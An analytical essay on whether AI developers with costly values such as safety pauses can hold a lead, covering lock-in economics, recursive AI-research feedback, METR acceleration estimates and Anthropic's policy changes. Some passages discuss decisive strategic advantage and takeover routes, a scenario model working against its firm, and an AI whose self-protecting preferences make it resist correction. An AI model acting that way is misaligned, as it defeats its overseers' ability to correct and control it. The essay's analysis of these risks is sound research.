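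Google already had billions of users of its search engine, phones and email when it launched Gemini. Monavista Daily says people often choose Gemini because it works well with Google's other services. An independent company with an equally good assistant would probably have found it much harder to reach 662 million people.

Consumers may tolerate more overhead than developers do because fewer of them compare products carefully. In the search experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people hardly reacted when the researchers made Bing's results worse. ChatGPT now carries advertising, which is a burden on its users, and still receives most visits. Monavista Daily reports that the advertising has annoyed some users, but these figures don't show how many left because of it.

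### How large an overhead could today's leaders carry?

Lisk estimates that a 10% price increase reduced developers' use of a product by about 8%, or about 11% under a different assumption about the size of the market. If developers react to lower performance as they do to a higher price, an overhead of 5% would reduce a leader's use by roughly 5%, and an overhead of 20% would reduce it by roughly 16–22%. These are short-run losses for groups of similar models, and the long-run losses would probably be larger.

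A leader could keep many developers despite a moderate overhead, mainly because developers want different things from an AI model. Similarly, in Arthur's model with constant returns, adopters with different tastes keep both technologies in use. This protection doesn't depend on being first or largest, and it doesn't stop a rival from growing faster.

A closed model would probably lose its quality lead if its overhead exceeded about 10%. Open models already perform about 90% as well on average, so they would then match the leader at a fraction of its price. Similarly, if a firm's values delayed each of its models by 13 weeks, open models would typically have matched its rivals' previous models by the time it released its own. Other closed developers are a more immediate threat, because they often match the leader already.

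Whether a company switches AI suppliers depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose it loses one month's benefit from its AI model when it switches. If it expects to gain from the switch for only three months, until the next generation of models, it will stay with an incumbent whose overhead is as high as 33%. If it counts the gain over a year, the limit is about 8%, and over three years it is less than 3%. Values that add overhead would affect every new model from the same firm, so the longer periods are more relevant if customers recognize the source of the disadvantage.

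Consumer assistants could perhaps carry an overhead of 10–20% for some years, judging by how little people reacted to worse search results. That estimate is much less certain, because search is a different product and most of those people were not paying for it. Users would also notice some of an assistant's values unusually easily in a chat. In Caoui's blind comparisons, people strongly disliked answers that were tentative or had a negative tone, so an assistant that admits its doubts or gives unwelcome news would lose some users to one that doesn't.

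## Could AI that speeds up AI research make an early lead permanent?

An AI leader gets only modest protection from its customers, but it may also get increasing returns from its own research. AI systems now write code, run experiments and suggest ideas for the people building the next ones. If a better system speeds up this work, the firm that owns it gets the next system sooner, and that system speeds up the work again. The firm doesn't need loyal customers for this, because it can use its best model internally before releasing it.

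### What a head start is worth

If better AI did not speed up research, a leader whose values slowed its research by a fraction c would lose c years of its lead each year to a rival advancing at a steady pace. A rival that started L years behind would therefore catch up after L/c years. A half-year lead would last ten years with a 5% slowdown, but only two and a half years with a 20% slowdown.

With feedback, research speed depends on how capable a firm's AI already is. The growth equation for competing molecules can describe this if we replace size with capability, the amount of work a firm's AI can do on a given number of chips. When the exponent p is above 1, more capable AI improves at a higher percentage rate, and the leader pulls away if its capability is more than (1 − c)^(−1/(p − 1)) times the rival's. At p = 1.2 and c = 5%, this threshold is 0.95⁻⁵, or about 1.29, so the leader needs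 to be about 29% ahead. If capability triples every year, a firm gains 29% in less than three months.

However, the leader takes a long time to pull away. Suppose again that p = 1.2 and c = 5%, and that the leader starts 40% ahead of a rival whose capability is initially tripling every year. After 3.6 years, the leader is not quite twice as capable as the rival. By then, the rival has improved about 2,500-fold. Although the capability gap widens, the rival's delay in reaching each of the leader's levels shrinks from three and a half months toward 26 days, because the overhead keeps slowing the leader down.

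In the equation, growth is hyperbolic, and capability becomes infinite after a finite time. Real capability can't, but acceleration does give the race something like a finish line. Let T be the time a lean firm would need to get there from the leader's present level. The leader needs T/(1 − c) and the rival needs T + L, so the leader finishes first if

L > T·c/(1 − c).

A leader that is half a year ahead but slowed 5% by its overhead wins if T, the time its remaining work would take without the overhead, is less than nine and a half years. This holds however progress accelerates, as long as the overhead slows the leader by the same fraction throughout and the rival learns nothing from the leader.

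If software eventually reaches a limit, the leader in the example stops there, and the rival reaches it less than a month later. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader can use that time to keep the rival out.

### How strong is the feedback?

The most detailed estimates come from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, modeled what happens once AI can do all the work of AI researchers while the number of chips stays fixed. Their main parameter is r, the returns to software research. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual way to estimate it:

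r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs).

For example, if a firm doubles its research effort in a year and its algorithms become 2.3 times as efficient, r is ln 2.3 / ln 2, or 1.2. Once AI does the research, doubling the algorithms' efficiency also doubles the research effort, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, with each doubling coming sooner than the last, and slows if r is below 1, because good ideas get harder to find faster than the researchers multiply.

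Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a central value of about 1.2. On a logarithmic scale, 58% of that range is above 1.

Converting r into the exponent p requires one more number. Ten times as many researchers don't work ten times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. If research speed rises with the number of researchers to the power λ, the standard growth model gives

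p = 1 + λ(1 − 1/r).

The table shows how far ahead a leader with an overhead of 5% then has to be.

| r | p if λ = 1 | Lead needed | p if λ = ½ | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.5 | No lead is enough | 0.25 | No lead is enough |
| 1 | 1 | No lead is enough | 1 | No lead is enough |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 36% | 1.08 | 85% |
| 3.6 | 1.72 | 7% | 1.36 | 15% |

An exponent of 1.2 therefore corresponds to an r of 1.25 if researchers never get in each other's way, and to about 1.67 if λ is one half. Both values are well within the range, but so are values that give no protection.

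Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

The central estimate is so close to 1 that small errors matter. Some algorithms help more when a firm trains larger models, so part of the measured gain in efficiency comes from extra chips. In one of Davidson's invented examples, a firm triples its training compute and calculates that its new algorithms are about 3.3 times as efficient. At the old scale, they would have been 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson considers this bias too small to slow an explosion significantly. But correcting for it in this example lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about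 a quarter, and the same correction would lower an estimate of 1.2 to about 0.9.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, examined two other obstacles. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and testing ideas often requires expensive computing. They found possible ways around both, such as getting more out of existing models, but nobody has tried them at the necessary scale.

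### What the AI firms' own data suggest

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved. Six weeks later, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release, in an interview described in Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), AI agents already control part of the computing power that Google uses to develop the next ones.

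Both statements could be true. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Google's four releases between October 13 and November 18 were variants of one generation, so they are weak evidence of how quickly the next generation will arrive.

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

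That estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers, and other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers, which is at least consistent with its having a lead worth protecting.

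METR also analyzed OpenAI's data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The data cover 13 models.

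This is weaker evidence of feedback than the factor of seven suggests. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger base models, so when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once. Broader capability indexes don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested in December that models may differ in how well they use longer answers, a difference that a measure of prediction would miss.

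The blogger nostalgebraist offers a similar explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount in late 2025. Each firm sped up once, with roughly steady progress before and after. Anthropic may have mastered the same technique a year after OpenAI.

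Feedback should instead make growth keep getting faster, but a gradual acceleration would be hard to see so far. At p = 1.2, research speed doubles only after capability has grown 32-fold, which takes more than two years if capability initially triples each year. The sudden doublings at OpenAI and Anthropic look more like the effect of a new technique, or of AI first becoming useful for research, than like smooth feedback with an exponent of 1.2. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

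Followers have continued to catch up. Google's previous full-sized model scored 30 on one index of intelligence, and its smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's new model scored 53, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By September 2026, any feedback the leaders had from using AI to speed up their research wasn't strong enough to stop a rival with Google's resources from catching up.

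### Could a lead of a few months be decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for an advantage large enough to let one project take control of the world. In Bostrom's account, whether a project gets one depends on how long the transition to superintelligence takes compared with the gap between competitors. If the transition takes days and the nearest competitor is months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else begins. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together.

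Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a gradual transition could have the same result. When everyone's progress speeds up, the same delay means a larger technology gap. A rival half a year behind would lack a year and a half of progress at today's pace if progress were three times as fast, and five years if it were ten times as fast.

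Davidson and Houlden cite an example from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which software improves a million-fold during an explosion. A firm goes from 30,000 AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, to 30 million that are far more capable and think 120 times as fast. If it reached that point even a few months before its rivals, it might find ways to disable their computers, buy up the supply of chips or persuade a government to shut those rivals down.

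None of this would happen automatically. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, from its first atomic test in July 1945 until the Soviet test in August 1949, but that lead did not enable it to stop the Soviet program. It might have tried harder if it had been willing to start a war. A leader's values can also put it at a disadvantage at this point, because a firm that refuses to sabotage its competitors has fewer ways to make its lead permanent, while a lean rival in the same position could use every available method.

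The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that one project could get so far ahead. In a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson argued that progress usually comes from many small innovations, which spread as competitors buy them, copy them or hire the people who know about them. Britain industrialized first, but other countries copied its machines and some eventually overtook it.

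At p = 1.2, with capability tripling every year, feedback widens the leader's lead by about 22% a year on a logarithmic scale, before subtracting the effect of its overhead. A rival that closes a quarter of the gap each year by imitation can therefore keep the leader from pulling away. But if research became ten times faster, the rival would have to close half the gap about every four months. Hanson's argument therefore depends on ideas spreading faster as researchers find them faster.

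Copying might keep rivals close to the leader. AIs that do research can also study a competitor's products quickly, and stealing a model gives a rival years of work at once. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, Chinese spies steal the leading American firm's model, and the Chinese project stays only months behind. But if a leader keeps its best models for its own use, rivals can't use those models' answers to train their own.

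In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own progress: by improving software, by improving chip designs, and by building more chip factories. A firm could keep the gains from better software to itself. But if progress also requires better or more chips, the leader depends on suppliers that can also sell to its competitors, and how fast those suppliers grow limits every firm. A rival with enough extra chips could then beat the leader even if the leader had better algorithms.

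Imitation and shared limits probably keep the leading firms close together for now. The case for a decisive lead rests mainly on what happens after AI can do nearly all research by itself, and no firm has reached that point.

### What happens when the leader spends its lead on caution?

A careful leader may also want to pause to test a new model or redesign one that behaves suspiciously, and each month it pauses shortens its lead by a month. If progress is steady, a leader half a year ahead with an overhead of 5% can stay ahead for ten years. A three-month pause cuts that to five years.

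If the race has a finish line, pauses and overhead both reduce the leader's head start. The table shows how many months a leader with a six-month head start could pause and still finish first.

| Time a lean firm would need from the leader's level | c = 1% | c = 5% | c = 20% | c = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.9 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 year | 5.9 | 5.4 | 3.0 | Rival finishes first |
| 3 years | 5.6 | 4.1 | Rival finishes first | Rival finishes first |

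If the finish is near, a leader with a small overhead keeps most of its lead and can use it for caution. A large overhead uses up the whole lead unless the race is almost over.

An overhead of 40% is plausible in research. Suppose a firm would not let AI help build more powerful AI. If METR is right that Anthropic has doubled its speed and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the firm would work at 1.2 times the old speed while its rivals worked at twice the old speed. That is an overhead of 40%, and under steady progress a rival half a year behind would catch up in 15 months. The overhead would grow as AI took over more of the work. Having people check the AI's work instead would slow the firm less, but this overhead could also grow, because human checkers don't get faster when the AI does.

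A one-month pause shortens the leader's lead by a month whenever it happens, but the rival makes far more progress in that month if research has already accelerated. A leader that waits to pause will know more about the systems it needs to test, but its overhead will have reduced its lead in the meantime. In *AI 2027*, the American firm faces this choice when it finds evidence that its newest model is working against it. The firm slows down in one ending and keeps racing in the other.

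If competitors all stopped at the same points, a leader would lose much less ground by being cautious. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for firms to adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. No firm would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI to a certain standard. A leader that waited three months at a limit would keep its lead if its rival later had to wait there just as long. But the rival might get through sooner by using safety methods the leader had already developed, and a firm outside the agreement would not wait. A limit on pretraining loss alone would also be incomplete, because a firm could stay within it while improving its models through reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems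 and write code.

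## Would a protected incumbent keep the values that cost it something?

Increasing returns protect whatever users would have to give up if they left. With QWERTY, that is the arrangement of the keys, because typists have learned it and manufacturers build for it. Any inefficiency in the layout survives too, because moving the letters to better places would make it a different layout. Customers stay with a firm because of its network, its low prices or the trouble of switching, and usually none of these would change if the firm dropped a costly rule about how it does business. Lock-in could therefore preserve a firm's position for decades even if its board soon abandoned its values.

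In the earlier example of an established network, a user who expects everyone else to stay will tolerate a total disadvantage of up to 11. Suppose the incumbent's values make its product worth 4 less to each user. It can then charge up to 7 more than its rival before any user would leave on their own. If it dropped those values, it could charge up to 11 more. The values therefore reduce the owner's profit by 4 per user, however strong the protection is. Protection lets the owner afford the values, but the owner still has the same reason to drop them every year.

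The owner would hesitate to drop those values if customers had chosen the firm for them, as a company might choose an AI supplier that it trusts with its data. A value could also become part of a standard. If an AI interface recorded every action for later inspection and thousands of programs relied on those records, removing the records would break the programs. The incumbent would be stuck with the expense, as typists are stuck with QWERTY.

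### What protected firms do with slack

Slack is the amount by which a firm can fall short of its best performance without losing its place. In 1935 the economist John Hicks suggested that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) tested what managers do when they have less to fear. In a sample of large American companies, 90% of chief executives owned less than 5% of their firm, so they bore little of the cost of pursuing their own goals. The main threat to them was a hostile takeover, in which a buyer acquires a badly run company and can replace its managers.

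From 1985 to 1991, thirty American states passed laws that made such takeovers much harder. The laws blocked mergers and asset sales between a company and a hostile buyer for three to five years unless the company's board had approved in advance. Each law covered firms incorporated in that state, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two plants in New York, one belonging to a Delaware corporation and the other to a California corporation, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. The plants shared a local economy, but only the Delaware corporation's managers were newly protected.

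In the protected plants, wages rose by about 1% for production workers and about 4% for white-collar workers. Firms closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, so their overall size hardly changed. Productivity fell, and the return on capital fell by nearly 1%. An earlier study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, *Is There Discretion in Wage Setting?*, had found a similar rise in annual wages of 1–2%, or about $500.

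Higher wages could mean that managers cared about their workers. Bertrand and Mullainathan think managers may also have raised wages to prevent conflict with them, and the drop in both plant closures and openings suggests that managers were avoiding difficult decisions. These were ordinary manufacturers, so the results mainly show what managers do with slack when nobody has planned a use for it.

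The laws protected managers from owners, whereas increasing returns protect a firm from its rivals. A firm with costly values usually needs both kinds of protection, unless its owners share those values. Even if rivals can't take its customers, owners who want more profit can replace the managers who insist on the values.

Laziness and values also use up the same slack. If an incumbent can survive a total overhead of 20% and laziness has already made it 12% less efficient, its values can cost no more than about 9% of what remains.

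Teams inside a protected firm still compete. Suppose two teams start with equal budgets, and the firm increases each team's budget in proportion to its results. If one team follows a rule that lowers its results by 5% and the other ignores the rule, their budgets diverge just as market shares do in the exponential baseline, until the team that ignores the rule has nearly all the money. Managers can prevent this by checking which teams follow the rule and rewarding them, but they will do so only if they want the rule to survive.

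### How Anthropic changed its commitments

Anthropic publishes its safety policy with a list of changes, so outsiders can see what happened to commitments that were expensive to keep. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to adding stricter safeguards whenever a model reached certain capability levels. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it also committed to pausing if it lacked the required safeguards. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. The table shows four of Anthropic's commitments and the reasons it gave for keeping or changing them.

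| Commitment | What happened | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block help with known chemical and biological weapons | Kept since May 2025 | Feasible at a reasonable cost |
| Protect models from theft by insiders | Narrowed in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders | The models' capabilities did not warrant it |
| Pause alone if safeguards are not ready | Replaced in February 2026 | One developer's pause could leave the world less safe |
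| Show the complete risk report to all staff with regular clearance | Narrowed in July 2026 to at least 200 employees | Some of the information is highly sensitive |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the third change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

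In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with competition. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly. It might also later need safeguards that no single company could provide, such as security against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic considered defining the future safeguards in a way that was easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

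Anthropic's new promises depend on its competitors. They apply to models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that help to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It promises this delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay its own model until its precautions match or exceed theirs.

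Neither promise covers a close competitor with weak safeguards. Such a competitor is a lean rival, and Anthropic would lose the most by pausing when it faces one. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases the promises don't cover.

The threshold for these promises may be close. METR's central estimate of Anthropic's recent speed-up was nearly a doubling, though Anthropic counts a doubling only if it also meets other conditions. But with several developers close together at the front, Anthropic would have trouble showing that nobody else was about to reach the same level.

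Anthropic did not have a secure lead when it dropped its commitment to pause, so its decision is only indirect evidence of what a protected incumbent would do. If we take Anthropic at its word, it would have been more willing to pause with a larger lead, and its new policy promises roughly that. But the blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any AI lab worthless.

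The policy is also easier to change than a technical standard. Anthropic revised it eight times in less than three years, while the letters on a QWERTY keyboard have stayed in place for well over a century. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission.

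Anthropic has filed a confidential draft that gives it the option of selling shares to the public, which could soon give new owners a say in the company. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form meant to keep short-term profit from overriding a company's mission. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts that a listing will force a choice between putting shareholders first and creating a dual-class structure, in which some shares carry more votes than others. Extra votes for insiders would protect managers much as the takeover laws did. The managers would then decide whether to use the slack for safety.

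A firm can also make its values less costly by getting competitors to adopt them, because a cost that every firm bears puts none at a disadvantage. Anthropic hoped its policy would have this effect, and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. It also reports that California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish theirs. Such a law holds a firm to its commitment even after its managers lose interest. So far, though, the laws Anthropic lists mainly require companies to publish how they assess and manage risks, which costs much less than a pause.

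### Could someone fix values directly?

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a stronger kind of permanence, global value lock-in. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost all human work.) It happens when powerful actors who could once have ended up with many different values all hold values from a much smaller set, and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Product lock-in, by contrast, holds users who might all prefer to leave together. The philosopher William MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the people in power after value lock-in may be able to change course but never want to.

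MacAskill describes how a dominant government could use AGI to make a constitution permanent. The government would first train an AGI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal. It would then build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to that AGI. Storing copies in many places would make the AGI hard to destroy. If later versions seemed to drift, the government could reload the original and ask it to check them, as if the US Supreme Court could consult James Madison. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's machines were built to do.

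This would remove the weakness in a company's policy, which is that the people who wrote it can rewrite it. But it would work only if the government could reliably give an AGI such a goal, and current alignment methods fall well short of that. Any mistake in the constitution, or in the AGI's understanding of it, would also become permanent.

Values could also last because the people or machines that hold them last. Societies change partly because leaders die and their successors disagree with them. An AI need not die, and its makers can choose the values of its successors. MacAskill expects that a dictator with this power would need little surveillance, because the population would be designed to approve of the regime. Even without a dictator, a society that gave all its successors its current moral views might lose one of the ways those views improve.

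Each time an AI firm trains a new model, it decides afresh how to design that successor. A costly value is more likely to survive if the AI itself has power over its successors and wants them to share that value. MacAskill mentions preferences that protect themselves, such as a wish to obey a religious teacher combined with a wish to keep that wish. An AI with such a preference would resist both its own firm's efforts to cut costs and any efforts to correct it.

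A government could become permanent in stages. Suppose it can make itself secure for ten years and uses that time to find a way to stay in power for another twenty, then forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, it has about a 35% chance of surviving the first ten, which together last more than 10,000 years. If every stage lasted only ten years, its chance of surviving that long would be practically zero.

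A "singleton" is Nick Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. According to *What is lock in*, Riedel considers values locked in if an AGI singleton holds them and they don't change over time. A singleton would have no rivals, so it could survive with an overhead that would ruin a firm with competitors. It could still lose its values through internal competition, for example if it gave more power to whichever of its parts grew fastest.

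### The case for limiting competition

A society could stop rivals from exploiting an incumbent's overhead, rather than make the incumbent strong enough to bear it. Sometimes an agreement is enough. Two countries in an arms race may both prefer smaller arsenals, so each gains if both hold back. But a rival that values growth or weapons for their own sake, like Shulman's Locusts, would gain nothing from such an agreement. Someone would have to prevent such rivals from arising, or stop them from growing large enough to win. That could mean banning certain kinds of AI and limiting how fast anyone may reproduce, arm or settle space.

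Assadi identifies three conditions that could each stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. Assadi assumes that competition wins if all three are absent, so the chance that it wins is at least the product of the probabilities that each is absent, given that the earlier ones are. Someone who puts each of these probabilities at one half has to accept a chance of at least one in eight.

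Unlike increasing returns, a defensive advantage can protect small groups as well as leaders. Assadi gives the example of the Andamanese, hunter-gatherers on Indian Ocean islands that farmers could not reach until ships improved. Some still live much as their ancestors did. Distance protected their way of life, which would have been at a severe disadvantage on the mainland.

Limiting competition could go badly wrong. Whoever enforced the limits would need to recognize dangerous rivals early and act before they did any harm, and would also have the power to suppress harmless newcomers. The world might also get much worse limits than their advocates had in mind. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who warns that a totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan adds that stagnation might even make such a government more stable, because a rule against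 all change is easier to follow than a rule against dangerous change. The American manufacturers stagnated in a milder way, opening fewer new plants and becoming less productive when their managers had less to fear.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill considers ways of slowing competition in AI. One is to let a single country get far enough ahead that it can stop and start. China might accept an American lead if the United States could credibly promise to share power and benefits and to respect Chinese sovereignty. MacAskill argues that the United States should prefer a guaranteed 80% of a very large gain to an 80% chance of all of it. Another proposal is an international project to build AGI.

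Both proposals could produce a single, extremely powerful entity. MacAskill therefore favors versions that divide power among several companies within the leading country, among allied democracies, or among all countries. Rules that only some countries follow instead burden the more responsible ones.

Rivals might also agree to slow down without ending their rivalry. Each would be tempted to cheat, because a short burst of progress could put it ahead before the other noticed. MacAskill is somewhat optimistic, because he thinks political leaders have little to gain from an economy that doubles every six months and could upset the order that put them in charge. He also expects each side's spies to discover cheating quickly, so a rival would gain less from it.

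### Protection works for any values

These forms of protection apply to good and bad values alike. In the growth model, the lead an incumbent needs depends on the size of its overhead, whether that overhead comes from honesty, a founder's vanity or the persecution of a minority. An incumbent with no overhead is the easiest to protect, and in Arthur's model an option with no overhead is also more likely to get ahead in the first place.

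Some incumbents lobby for their own protection. Companies that feared a takeover lobbied for many of the American anti-takeover laws, and Arizona's became known as the "Greyhound Bill" because executives of the bus company Greyhound had practically written it. An AI developer could ask a government to restrain its competitors for the sake of safety, but nobody could be sure that the developer would use the resulting slack for safety.

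MacAskill suggests making major new laws and institutions explicitly temporary, so that they lapse unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and these took effect four years later. According to Forethought, the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

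A renewal date lets people remove an incumbent whose values turn out to be bad, but it also gives an incumbent the chance to drop good values that have become a burden.
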